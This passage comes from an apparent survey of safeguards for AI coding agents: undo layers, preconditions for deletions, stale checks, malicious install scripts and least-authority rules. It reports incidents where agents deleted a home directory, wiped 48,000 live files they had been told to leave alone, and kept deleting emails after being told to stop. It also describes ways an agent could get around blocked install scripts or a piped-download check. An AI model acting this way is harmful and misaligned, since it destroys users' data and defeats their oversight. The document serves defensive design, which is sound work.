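When changes are kept in a separate layer, an agent can use several layers at once and try a different solution in each. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose an operating-system feature for this. Their filesystem, BranchFS, can create a branch in about a third of a millisecond, however many files the project has. While branches exist, the original is read-only. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others, so it never has to combine two sets of changes. They also propose a system call, `branch()`, that would create the branches' processes, keep them apart and stop the remaining ones after one commits, but they haven't implemented it yet.

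BranchFS has gaps in both safety and convenience. A symbolic link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file. When Zhong and colleagues compared BranchFS with YoloFS, BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug kept it from getting any further.

Restoring files may not be enough if a program is running, because part of its state is in memory. A database server, for example, may hold records it hasn't yet written to disk. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore clones a whole running container, with its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. It builds on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel and runs as an ordinary process, so it controls all the state it has to copy and needs no administrator rights. It applies copy-on-write to memory too, so the clones share each 4-kilobyte block until one of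 them changes it. Cloning a session of a chip-design program took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for the agent to save the session to disk and reload it.

The state also includes the agent's conversation with its model, which still contains the failed attempt after YoloFS restores the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both. It saves the conversation and the project files each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent picks an earlier point to return to and summarises what it has learnt, and the system adds this summary to the restored conversation. On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding led to higher success rates than continuing, starting again with notes, or having another model check each action, with both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

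The systems differ in what they can return to an earlier state:

| System | Files | Running programs | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try` | whole disk | no | no |
| YoloFS | whole disk | no | no |
| BranchFS | the project | no | no |
| TimeTravelContainer | the container | yes | no |
| AgentRewind | the project | no | yes |

### Effects that nobody can take back

Zhuang and colleagues list what AgentRewind can't undo: network requests, calls to outside services, the state of programs running elsewhere, and anything else outside the project's files. It does avoid repeating these effects, because it restores earlier steps from a log instead of rerunning them. The other systems can't unsend a message either. If a script deletes a customer's account on a remote server, discarding the overlay restores the script's log file but not the account.

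Exposing a secret is also hard to undo. Rewinding to the step before an agent read a key removes the key from the conversation, but not from the queries the harness has already sent to the model's provider.

An overlay can simulate a disk because files behave predictably, but no tool can simulate an arbitrary server, because the server's replies can't be predicted. Horowitz and Heer suggest stopping the script at each request and showing it to the user, who can cancel the run, let the request through, or type the reply they expect so the script can continue. Wang and Zheng suggest holding all outgoing messages until the commit. This would work for an email, but not for a package installer, which can't continue until its download arrives. Neither pair has tested these ideas.

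*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a way to let agents use keys without reading them. Programs in the agent's copy have only a placeholder for each key. A proxy outside the copy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the request goes to the right host with a permitted method and path. The agent therefore cannot reveal the key, though it can still send a permitted request that the user regrets.

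For effects like these, then, the harness still has to decide beforehand, and it needs the same kinds of rules as a sandbox.

### One run, on files that may change

A list of changes is exact for one run from one starting state. That is enough if the harness commits the recorded changes, as `try` and YoloFS do, but not if it runs the command again and relies on the old list. Suppose an agent does a dry run of `cd build; rm -rf *` while `build` exists. The list contains only files in `build`, and the user approves the command. If something removes `build` before the real run, `cd` fails and `rm` deletes the project's files instead. ShellVis has this weakness too, because its users run the finished script themselves. Some changes also do harm only later, when another program runs the changed file.

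Files can also change between the start of a run and the commit. While an agent works on its copy of `main.c`, Ana may fix a bug in the original. If the harness then replaces the original with the agent's version, her fix is lost. BranchFS prevents this by making the original read-only, so Ana can't work on it in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

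Zhao uses a three-way merge, which compares the starting version of the file, the current original and the agent's copy. If only the agent changed the file, the harness installs the agent's version. If Ana and the agent changed different lines, it keeps both changes, and if they changed the same lines, it reports a conflict. Changes to different lines can still clash, for example when Ana renames a function and the agent adds a call under the old name, so the harness can run a check, such as the project's tests, on the merged files before it changes the originals. In a small test, Zhao's system caught all ten conflicts of each kind.

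A merge only compares files that someone has changed. If the agent reads a price in one file and writes it into another, and Ana corrects the price in the first file before the commit, the merge finds no conflict and the second file keeps the old price.

The list of changes can also be incomplete. To save time, Zhao's system doesn't read a file whose size and modification time match the original's, unless the file is very recent. If an agent rewrites a file at the same length and restores its old modification time, the edit won't appear in the list. Zhao considers this failure safe because the edit never reaches the real files. But any tests that passed in the copy ran with the edit in place, so they might not pass on the real files.

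### Reading the list

Someone has to decide whether the changes are acceptable. Zhao compared ways of asking for approval on 28,087 actions from 52 real agent sessions. Asking before each change would have interrupted 53.3% of the actions, asking only about commands that weren't on a permitted list would have interrupted 28.5%, and asking only when the agent commits its changes would have interrupted 1.1%. But each question at commit covers far more changes. Zhao estimates reviewing time at five seconds per question, which may be enough for a command but not for a list of several hundred files. Users who tire of approving commands may also tire of approving lists.

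`try` can summarise the list of changes or filter it by path, and the agent can read it first, as in the YoloFS tests. For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the changes. After `make clean`, a harness can accept the run if the list contains only deletions of files ending in `.o` and no such file is left in the project. This check takes a few lines of code and covers both the prohibition and the required outcome. The deployment request, though, doesn't specify whether `src/` should survive, so the user has to decide.

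## How far effects depend on the state of the machine

`try` lists the changes made by one run from one starting state, whereas the rules in *CARE* give a command the same score on every machine. The five approaches differ on whether one can specify a command by itself or only in a given state. The effects of commands that change files nearly always depend on the state, but a specification can define the states it covers.

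### A command as a relation between states

Even a simple command can have different effects depending on the state of the machine. Lamprou and colleagues describe `rm path` as deleting the path and exiting with status 0 if the path is a file. If it is a directory or doesn't exist, `rm` changes nothing and exits with status 1. The meaning of a command is therefore a relation, the set of all pairs (s, s′) such that the command, started in state s, can leave the machine in state s′. One starting state can lead to several end states, for example if a script starts two programs that write to the same file at the same time.

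A specification then consists of a precondition P on the state before the run and a postcondition Q on the states before and after. A command with the relation R meets the specification if:

```
for all s and s′:  if P(s) and (s, s′) is in R, then Q(s, s′)
```

Q has to mention both states because a frame condition, such as "no file outside the project has changed", compares them. If the harness stops commands after a time limit, R also has to include the half-finished states this can leave behind.

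For `echo hello`, the precondition P can be "any state", because the command never changes a file. A filter that reads only the command text in effect uses this precondition for every command. But `rm -rf "$D"/*` destroys something valuable in at least one state, so a filter that covered every state would always have to refuse it. Unlike SaSh, a harness deals with a single machine, so it only needs to establish that P holds there.

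### The precondition for one deletion

Suppose an agent may delete files and directories only under a workspace W, such as `/home/ana/game`, and proposes `rm -rf "$D"/*`. The postcondition is that everything outside W stays unchanged. We can find the precondition by following the command step by step.

The shell first replaces `$D` with its value. If D is empty, the argument becomes `/*`, as in the Steam updater. The shell then looks up the directory and lists the names in it. The kernel follows links and `..` on the way and starts from the current directory if the path is relative. Both `/home/ana/game/../..` and `/home/ana/game/old`, if `old` is a symbolic link to Ana's photographs, begin with the right text and lead out of W. Finally, the deleting program works its way down through the subdirectories. When GNU's `rm -rf` meets a symbolic link there, it deletes the link and leaves the target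 alone, but another program might go through the link and delete what it finds. The command is therefore safe if:

- D is set and not empty;
- D, with every link and `..` resolved, is W or a directory inside it;
- the deleting program doesn't follow links out of W.

The condition on an empty D is needed because Python's `os.path.realpath("")` returns the current directory. A Python harness that checked only that D resolves to a path inside W would approve an empty D whenever the agent was working inside W, and the shell would then expand the command to `rm -rf /*`.

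These conditions ensure only that the command obeys the prohibition. The pattern `*` skips names that begin with a dot, so the command can obey it and still leave a `.cache` directory behind. If the user wants D to be empty afterwards, the precondition must also require that D contain no hidden files or directories.

### How the other two conditions failed

In August 2026, an agent broke the condition on where D leads while testing a safeguard against that mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clean up the temporary directories that his agents left behind. Claude tested whether the script would recognise `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous targets, and the script did. The test's cleanup step then deleted the home directory, because it used the same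 variable name for the directory to remove as for the path under test. The variable was set, so a check for an empty value would not have prevented the deletion. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other traces.

The condition on links failed in September 2026, according to a developer's Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* attributes the account to the developer, and no independent investigation has confirmed it. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project with a fresh one.

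The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows directories that lead to another directory on the same computer, and these led back to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent wrote a cleanup script in Python and meant it not to follow symbolic links. But a junction isn't a symbolic link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted files in the directories they led to. Of the 55,550 files it removed, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were live. The script also deleted most of the project's Git data, so Git could still list 7,221 paths but not restore their contents.

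If the account is right, the script had the correct starting directory, and that directory was inside the area it was allowed to clear. Only the condition on links failed, because the script's test for links missed junctions. Python's usual test, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python added a separate test for junctions only in version 3.12. A reviewer who saw the agent test for links before deleting anything could easily have considered the script safe.

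### What else the result depends on

Even these conditions assume that `rm` is the usual program on an ordinary machine. Other parts of the state can change the result without changing the command:

| Part of the state | Example |
|---|---|
| Working directory | `rm -rf build` deletes a different directory in each project |
| Search path, the list of directories where the shell looks for programs | if the project's `bin` directory comes first and contains a program called `rm`, the shell runs that one |
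| Environment variables | `git commit` records changes in another repository if `GIT_DIR` names one |
| Program versions | on Windows, Python's `shutil.rmtree` emptied the directories behind junctions until version 3.8 |
| Mounts, which make one directory appear inside another | if someone has mounted Ana's photographs at `game/data`, `rm -rf game/*` deletes them |
| Privileges | `rm -rf /*` deletes Ana's own files if she runs it, and the whole system if an administrator does |
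| Other processes | deleting `/tmp/job` ruins the work of another agent that is compiling there |

Mounts require a further condition, that nothing from outside W appears below D. The `--one-file-system` option of GNU `rm` skips directories on another file system, but it doesn't help if the mounted directory is on the same one. The condition on links doesn't help either, because a mount is not a link.

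The list of conditions for `rm` is fairly short because its behaviour is well known. The precondition for `make clean` can depend on any file that the Makefile or its scripts read, so a harness would have to work out what state to check separately for each project.

### When a check is out of date

When a harness checks the precondition, it establishes it only for that moment. Suppose the harness resolves D to `/home/ana/game/old` and asks Ana for approval. Before she answers five minutes later, a build script moves `old` to a larger disk and leaves a link in its place. The command that the harness checked and Ana approved now deletes files outside W. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An attacker can cause it on purpose, but ordinary activity can cause it too.

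Agents lengthen the gap between checking the machine's state and acting on it, because the model has to read one result before it can choose the next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, finds that this can take several seconds or more, during which the page can change. It attributes the problem to the lack of any operation that checks the page and acts on it in a single step. It proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before acting, which reduces the risk but can't remove it.

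Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, labelled 56 of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from AgentDojo as ones where the agent reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. Fusing the check and the action into one tool worked best, cutting the average gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, because the model no longer ran in between.

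With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained the weakness fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why so few runs had it when nearly all the plans did, and the figures count opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Evidence about shell commands is even thinner. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on stale checks, the browser study and Lilienthal and Hong's.

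### Checking at the moment of use

The simplest response is to put the check into the command:

```
dir=$(realpath "$D/")
case "$dir/" in
  "$W"/*) rm -rf "$dir"/* ;;
esac
```

This resolves D just before the deletion and goes ahead only if the result is W or lies below it. The slash after `$D` turns an empty value into `/`, which doesn't match. The slash after `$dir` lets W itself match, but not a neighbouring directory such as `/home/ana/game-old`. The guard works only if W isn't empty. Otherwise every path matches, and the guard allows any deletion.

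Another process could also swap a directory for a link in the short time between the second line and the third. Preventing this takes help from the kernel. A Linux program can open W once and then use the system call `openat2` to open further paths only if they stay beneath it. The kernel checks and opens each path in the same step. The program can then delete files by name within a directory it already holds open, so renaming that directory or putting a link in its place no longer redirects the deletion.

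A harness can't rewrite every program an agent runs to work this way, but it can get a similar effect with Landlock, which applies its rules whenever a program tries to open or delete something. A Landlock rule enforces the postcondition directly, whichever condition has failed. The harness then has to get only the rule right, and it can use the precondition to predict whether the rule will block the command.

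### Fixing the environment

A harness can also remove most of the variation by starting each command in a fresh container made from the same image. The image fixes the programs and their versions, the variables, the search path and the user's privileges, and the container keeps out other programs on the machine. A link to a directory outside the container leads nowhere, so the condition on links holds without a check. NixOS, a version of Linux, goes further by giving each package and configuration file its own unchangeable location, which forces every configuration to state exactly what it depends on.

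The project still has to come from outside the container. If the harness mounts Ana's real directory, `rm` deletes her real files. If it copies the directory, it has to copy the changes back later, as staging does. A container therefore determines which `rm` runs and with what rights, but not what D contains.

An agent's success in a fixed environment is also weak evidence that it will succeed in another. TechRadar reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, first tried an agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as intended. When she gave it her real inbox in February 2026, it deleted and archived hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop.

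### Describing the end state

Configuration tools change the form of the request. Their users describe the state they want, and the tool compares it with the machine and does whatever is missing. The difference matters even for one line of text. This command adds a setting to a file:

```
echo 'export EDITOR=vim' >> ~/.bashrc
```

An agent that runs it twice, perhaps because the first reply got lost, adds the line twice. The version below adds the line only if it isn't there yet, so its postcondition is simply that the file contains the line:

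```
grep -qxF 'export EDITOR=vim' ~/.bashrc || echo 'export EDITOR=vim' >> ~/.bashrc
```

Some tools also record the state on which a plan was based. Terraform, which sets up cloud servers, can save a plan for later and will not apply it if its record of the servers has changed since. This check does not detect changes that somebody made to a server without using Terraform.

*Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) examines how far such descriptions can be trusted in the case of Puppet, a widely used configuration tool. A Puppet file, called a manifest, might state that the editor vim should be present, that the user `carol` should exist, and that her home directory should contain a settings file for vim. Puppet may carry out these items in any order unless the manifest specifies one. If it tries to create the settings file before Carol's account, it stops with an error, which a test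 that happened to use the other order would not reveal.

Their tool, Rehearsal, defines a manifest's meaning much like the relation R above, as a function from a starting state to the set of all outcomes that the permitted orders can produce, with "error" as one possible outcome. A manifest is deterministic if this set has exactly one member for every starting state. Rehearsal also checks whether a manifest is idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing.

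A manifest can be deterministic without being idempotent. One of the paper's examples asks for the Go compiler to be present and Perl to be absent. On Ubuntu 14.04, Go needs Perl, so installing Go also installs Perl, and removing Perl also removes Go. If the manifest specifies that Perl is removed first, each run has only one possible outcome. But a machine that starts with neither ends up with both, and the next run removes both. No order can fix this, because the manifest describes an impossible state.

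To check a manifest, Rehearsal translates each item into a small, loop-free language of file operations, then uses the solver Z3 to search for a starting state from which two permitted orders of the items give different results. A specification can easily overlook part of that state. For example, an operation that removes a directory only if it is empty depends on every file there, including files the manifest never names. Rehearsal adds an invented file to each such directory so that Z3 also considers the case where an unnamed file is present.

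Shambaugh and colleagues first tried installing everything in different orders in separate containers and comparing the files. This took several hours for manifests with fewer than ten items. Rehearsal took less than two seconds on each of 13 real manifests once it discarded files and orders that couldn't affect the answer. Six of the 13 were non-deterministic, mostly because they didn't state that a package had to come before its settings file. Once repaired, all six passed the checks for determinism and idempotence.

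Rehearsal's determinism result holds for every starting state in its model, a guarantee no one can give for `rm -rf "$D"/*`. The guarantee is still modest, because a manifest that always fails counts as deterministic, and one that succeeds may leave different machines in different states. The result also depends on Puppet's language being restricted. Shambaugh and colleagues chose manifests without embedded shell scripts, because such scripts can do anything to the files. Agents mostly write shell scripts. The researchers also modeled a package as a list of the files it contains, so the model misses any files that the package's installation script creates.

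## Code that installs, downloads or writes other code

Rehearsal models a package as a list of files, but many packages also contain a script that runs during installation. Such a script is second-order code, meaning code that an action causes to run but does not contain. An agent that runs `npm install`, the usual command for adding JavaScript packages to a project, may start programs written by dozens of strangers. These programs may still be on a server when the harness checks the command.

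### Five forms

The forms differ in when the code first exists on the machine and in what starts it:

| Form | When the code first exists | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Package install hook | partway through the install command, when the package arrives | the package manager |
| Build script | when the package arrives, or once the build tool has compiled it | the build tool |
| Download piped into a shell | while the command runs, and never as a file | a shell that the command starts |
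| Script the agent writes | when the agent writes it, before the command that runs it | a later command from the agent |
| File that acts later | when any command writes it | another program, perhaps days later |

An npm package can list commands in its `package.json` file for npm to run before, during or after installation. These commands run with all the user's rights, even when they come from a package installed only because another package depends on it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages by other people.

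Build scripts do a similar job in other languages. Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies*, compared the package systems of seven languages. Python's installer runs a package's `setup.py` file if the package arrives as source code, but runs nothing if it arrives ready-built. Ruby and Rust packages can also run code while being built. Ladisa and colleagues found no such step for Go or Java packages, but in all seven languages a package's code can run later, as part of a program that uses the package.

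A script the agent writes is the easiest form to check, because its text usually passes through the harness. But the command `python3 tidy.py` contains only the file's name, and another program may have changed the file since the agent wrote it.

Some files affect what code runs later. They include settings files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs on events such as a commit. In February 2026, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that a settings file inside a package fetched with Git could change which program npm ran as Git, so the package's author could run code on the user's machine even if the user had switched off install scripts.

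### Downloads piped into a shell

Many installation guides contain a line like this:

```
curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash
```

A command such as `curl <url> | bash` downloads a script and runs it as it arrives, so nobody can read the script first. The server can also send different scripts to different visitors. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, points out that an agent may run such a command simply because a project's README recommends it.

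Monperrus built a check that Claude Code runs before each shell command. The check uses Semgrep, a tool that searches code by structure, to parse the command and look for a pipe from `curl` or `wget` into any of ten shells. Searching the text for `| bash` would be less reliable, because it would miss `|bash` and block a harmless `echo` that prints the phrase.

In a test with seven commands, the check blocked all five piped downloads and allowed the two harmless commands. This shows only that the rule works as written. The rule covers only shells, so it would allow a download piped into `python3`. If Semgrep is missing, the check blocks every command, but if `jq`, which extracts the command from the harness's message, is missing, the check allows every command.

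Monperrus stresses that the check also doesn't block an agent that saves the script to a file and then runs it. He considers this an improvement, because the agent or the user can now read the script before it runs, but "this is not a security guarantee". Comparing the file with a published checksum would be a stronger control, but publishers rarely provide checksums, and an attacker who controls the server that holds the checksum can change it too.

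Saving the script first leaves an interval when the code is on the machine but hasn't run. Package managers have been changing their defaults to create the same interval for install scripts.

### How common install scripts are

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) analysed the metadata of 1.63 million npm packages from June 2021. Of these, 2.2% had install scripts, compared with 93.9% of 3,635 malicious packages. In the newer collection by Guo and colleagues, 81.6% of 6,420 malicious package versions declared an install hook.

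The true share may be lower, because both collections contain only malware that somebody found, and detection tools look for install scripts. GuardDog, one of the best tools that Guo and colleagues tested, made over 90% of its detections with two rules, one of which covers install scripts.

An install script is weak evidence that a package is malicious. When Zahan and colleagues searched install scripts for suspicious content, such as download commands and the paths of password files, they found it in 74 packages, of which only 11 were malicious. The others had ordinary reasons for it. Many popular packages also need install scripts. Of the 14,892 most popular, 362 had them, and an average of 1,416 other packages depended directly on each.

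A ban on install scripts would also affect a larger share of projects than of packages. If a project installs 79 packages and each has a 2.2% chance of having an install script, the chance that at least one has a script is 83%. This estimate is rough because projects don't choose packages at random.

### What package managers changed

In November 2025, a self-replicating program spread through npm, using install scripts to steal credentials and sometimes wiping developers' files. *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Sobol, 2025) reports 796 compromised packages. This figure is second-hand, since Sobol is an engineer at the *Seattle Times*, which escaped the attack. In March 2026, *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) described an attack on the popular package axios that also relied on an install script, in a newly added dependency.

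Some package managers had already changed their defaults. Bun blocks the install scripts of dependencies unless they are on a list of trusted packages. pnpm, an alternative to npm, began blocking them in January 2025, according to Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*. The later steps come from the announcements of pnpm's lead maintainer, in Kochan's *pnpm in 2025* (2025), *pnpm 10.26* and *pnpm 11.0*, and of npm's owner, in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) and *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026):

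| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | pnpm 10.0 | no install scripts from dependencies unless the user allows them |
| September 2025 | pnpm 10.16 | users can refuse releases younger than a chosen age |
| December 2025 | pnpm 10.26 | the block also covers preparation scripts in packages fetched with Git |
| February 2026 | npm 11.10 | users can refuse packages fetched with Git |
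| April 2026 | pnpm 11.0 | by default, pnpm waits until a release is one day old |
| July 2026 | npm 12 | by default, no install scripts from dependencies, and no packages from Git or other web addresses |

The change to npm probably matters most, because npm is the default package manager for so many developers. npm 12 also blocks build instructions for C or C++ code, which npm used to run automatically even when a package had no install script. A developer can list the blocked scripts, approve some of them and save the approvals in the project's `package.json`.

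`package.json` is a weak place to keep script approvals when an agent does the installing, because a coding agent can normally edit the file to add dependencies. If a build fails because npm blocked a script, the agent can approve the script unless the harness lets only the user run the approval command and edit that part of the file.

According to the release notes in *npm pnpm 10.2.0*, packages that users run directly with `pnpm dlx` may still run install scripts by default. Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop a package's code from running when the project's tests load the package. Of the 6,420 malicious versions that Guo and colleagues collected, 1,184 had no install hook, and attackers can move the code in the others out of the hooks. In the GitHub discussion of pnpm's change, one participant conceded that it "only makes one attack vector harder".

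### One build, five proposals

Zhong and colleagues give an example of second-order code in an ordinary build. An agent runs `cargo build` to compile a Rust project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's private key and changes the user's shell settings. Suppose the project is a version of Ana's game, and the dependency is a package for playing sound.

Cargo first downloads any packages that aren't yet on the machine. If a package has a build script, Cargo compiles and runs the script before compiling the package itself. A harmless build script might look for a sound library on the machine and report its location to Cargo. The harmful one would do the same and also read the key, all before Cargo compiles Ana's own code.

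A filter that reads only the command text has only the words `cargo build` to check, just as it had only `make clean`. Its rules also apply only to commands that the agent proposes, so they don't affect any program that Cargo starts.

When a script calls `cargo`, an analyser such as SaSh identifies the command only by name and treats it as harmless unless someone has written a specification for it. Trial runs like Caruca's wouldn't help, because the effects of `cargo`, like those of `make`, depend on the project. A harness could instead download the packages and analyse their build scripts, but these are full Rust programs that may legitimately read files and start other programs.

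Detectors for malicious npm packages show how hard it is to judge such code. Guo and colleagues distinguish what code can do from what its author intends, and note that build scripts and attacks can use the same function to start programs. One tool, which flags any package that uses sensitive functions, caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. The most accurate tool, IntelGuard, gives a language model examples of known malware to compare with the code. It caught 93.8% and wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages. Another tool used the same model without the examples and caught only 44.4%. The model's success therefore seems to depend on resemblance to known attacks, so the examples may not help against a new kind of attack.

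TACIT checks the agent's program but not the `cargo` process that the program starts. Like any outside program, Cargo runs with the user's ambient authority, and so does the build script, unless an outer sandbox restricts them.

A capability-safe language is better at limiting what packages written in that language can do. In Hardened JavaScript, for example, a game could run a sound package in its own compartment and pass it only an object for the loudspeaker. But an npm install hook runs before any compartment exists, so the harness has to block it or confine it by other means.

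The build script doesn't escape the operating-system boundary, because it inherits Cargo's Landlock and seccomp rules. If the rules deny access to the directory with Ana's keys and allow writing only in the project and Cargo's package cache, the script can't read her keys or change her shell settings.

Besides limits, child programs inherit the user's identity and a copy of the environment variables, which often contain access keys. A program can read its own variables without a system call, so no rule about system calls can stop it. The harness has to remove such keys from the environment before it starts the build.

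The build script also inherits permissions that only Cargo needs. Cargo uses the network to download packages, so a build script that starts in the same sandbox can use the network too. The harness can avoid this by dividing the command:

```
cargo fetch
cargo build --offline
```

The first command downloads the packages without running their build scripts, and the second can run in a sandbox without network access. The harness can inspect the build scripts between the two commands. The lock file records a checksum for each package from the registry and fixes exactly which versions Cargo will use. However, the build fails if a build script has to download something itself, as some do.

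Staging also covers everything that Cargo starts, including the build script, because those programs' changes land in the same layer as Cargo's. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, YoloFS prompts the user for permission to let the script read the key, and the user refuses. The agent then learns of the blocked read and the changed shell settings, undoes the build and tries a different package. The example illustrates the design and is not a test result.

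If the build script instead puts harmful code into the compiled game, the list of changes doesn't reveal it, because the game file is on the list after every successful build. The operating-system rules are attached to processes, not files, so they no longer apply when Ana starts the game from her own terminal the next day. ActPlane's labels do pass from processes to files, but only while ActPlane is running.

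### No more authority than the least trusted source

One general rule would cover the finished game as well as the build script. It states that code may run with no more authority than the least trusted source that shaped it. Security researchers have studied rules of this kind since the 1970s, under names such as the low-water-mark policy. If A(s) is the set of actions that a source s may take, and the sources s₁ to sₙ shaped a program x, the rule is:

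```
A(x) = A(s₁) ∩ A(s₂) ∩ ... ∩ A(sₙ)
```

A program built from several sources may take only those actions that all its sources may take. Ana's own code might be allowed to use her home directory and the network, while a package from a stranger may write only to the build directory. A game compiled from both may write only to the build directory.

GitHub has recently applied the rule in particular cases. GitHub Actions builds and tests projects on GitHub's servers, sometimes with access to the project's credentials. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and some projects used to run strangers' proposed code with those credentials. GitHub says that in June 2026 the standard step for fetching code began to refuse such code in commonly exploited situations, unless the project opts out.

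Another change from the same month stops runs that anyone can trigger from modifying the cache they share with other runs. Previously, an untrusted run could plant something in the cache that a run with credentials would use later. The limit had to cover the cached files because the later run had its own, higher authority.

pnpm also made a change in June 2026 that fits the rule. It used to fill in the values of environment variables in a project's settings files, and Kochan explains that a malicious project could use this to steal secrets. pnpm now leaves the placeholders unfilled in settings for registries and credentials that come from the project. He calls the fix "a breaking change for some setups", because some honest projects relied on the old behaviour.

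Without exceptions, the rule would make ordinary development almost impossible. Once Ana's game includes the sound package, it can no longer save scores in her home directory. The tests run the game, so their output also comes partly from the package. The agent reads that output before it writes its next change, so the package's limits apply to that change too. After one build, the agent is no longer allowed to push its work to the project's server, because the sound package isn't allowed to use the network. A rule that counts every source would also have to count the compiler and everything used to build it.

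Even milder limits seem to get in the way. Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 involved sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too loose within their boundaries. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. Users sometimes switched the sandbox off after repeated requests to run a command outside it.

A workable version therefore needs exceptions, in which somebody vouches for a piece of code and so raises its authority. The approval lists of npm and pnpm are exceptions of this kind, and it matters how narrow they are. Kochan gives two examples from pnpm's settings:

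```
allowBuilds:
  esbuild: true
  nx@21.6.4: true
```

The first entry approves every version of `esbuild`, including one that an attacker might publish after taking over a maintainer's account. The second approves a single version of `nx`, which Ana could have examined, but she has to approve each update. pnpm's one-day wait helps with the first kind of entry, because others may discover a malicious release before Ana installs it. The wait also delays harmless updates, including urgent fixes unless the user exempts them.

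Since May 2026, npm has also let projects require a person to approve each new version before the public can install it, GitHub reports. The build server can then use strangers' packages and still prepare a release, because it cannot publish the release on its own. The person who approves the release still has to decide whether to trust a compiled program, with little more information than Ana has when she reads `cargo build`.

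## Confinement by language or by process: Java, browsers and WebAssembly

Opening a web page is much like Ana running `cargo build`, because the page can contain strangers' programs that start at once. Browsers have run such programs since 1995, and their makers have tried two ways of confining them. With a language boundary, the stranger's code shares a process and its memory with trusted code, and the rules of the language keep the two apart. With a process boundary, the stranger's code runs in its own process, and the kernel and the processor separate it from everything else. TACIT uses a language boundary, and Landlock uses a process boundary.

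In the 1990s, confinement by language looked like a better choice than confinement by process. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues argued in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* that software protection could support more varied policies than hardware protection and might run much faster. A call within a process takes far less time than a message between two processes.

### How Java confined applets

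An applet was a small Java program, such as a game or a chart, that a web page delivered and the browser ran. Java compiles programs into bytecode, instructions for an imaginary computer that the Java virtual machine simulates. An attacker can write bytecode by hand and bypass the compiler's checks, so a verifier in the virtual machine works out what type of value each instruction will receive before a method runs. It rejects the code if, for example, an instruction would use the number 5 as a reference to an object. The verifier treats both sides of every branch as possible, so it also rejects some code that would never go wrong.

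The rest of the design depends on this check. Wallach and Felten explain in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998) that type safety lets a module keep its variables private, so that other code has to go through methods that check for permission. One private variable holds the Security Manager, the object that decides whether code may use a file or a network connection. If an applet could write to arbitrary memory, it could set this variable to `null` and disable every permission check.

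In Java 1.0, the Security Manager approved every dangerous operation for programs installed on the machine and refused it for applets. Checking before each of these operations was feasible because the library had only eight packages. Java 1.2 replaced this rule with separate permissions for separate pieces of code. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, describes this history in *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal for changing the Java platform.

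The Security Manager then had to establish on whose behalf a file was about to be opened. Java did this by stack inspection. When one method calls another, the virtual machine adds a frame to the call stack, and it removes the frame when the method returns. Suppose an applet draws a clock and calls Java's library for the local time. The library has to read a file with time-zone data, although the applet has no right to read files. At that moment, the stack looks like this:

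```
newest   open a file             library
         read time-zone data     library, privilege flag set
         get the local time      library
oldest   draw the clock          applet
```

In Wallach and Felten's simplified account, the check goes through the frames from newest to oldest. It allows the operation if it reaches a frame with a privilege flag, and refuses if it reaches an untrusted frame first. Only library code can set the flag, and the flag disappears when the method returns. Here the check reaches the flag before the applet's frame, so the clock works. If the applet tries to open Ana's private key, either directly or by passing the key's path to a library method that opens files without setting the flag, the check reaches the applet's frame first and refuses. This rule would have stopped Norm Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing records, because the user's frame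 would have been on the stack.

A later model of the mechanism, *Stack Inspection*, points out that the decision depends only on the calls still in progress. Suppose a trusted program calls an applet to get the name of a file to display. The applet returns the path of the private key and its frame leaves the stack, so the trusted program opens the file with nothing untrusted on the stack. The same problem arises when an agent obeys a web page it read ten steps earlier, because the page isn't part of any call that the kernel or the runtime could inspect. Naumann and colleagues note that checking the whole history of the run closes this gap, but may stop authorised code because less trusted code ran before it. Ana had this problem when the sound package's limits spread to her whole project.

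### How the Java sandbox failed

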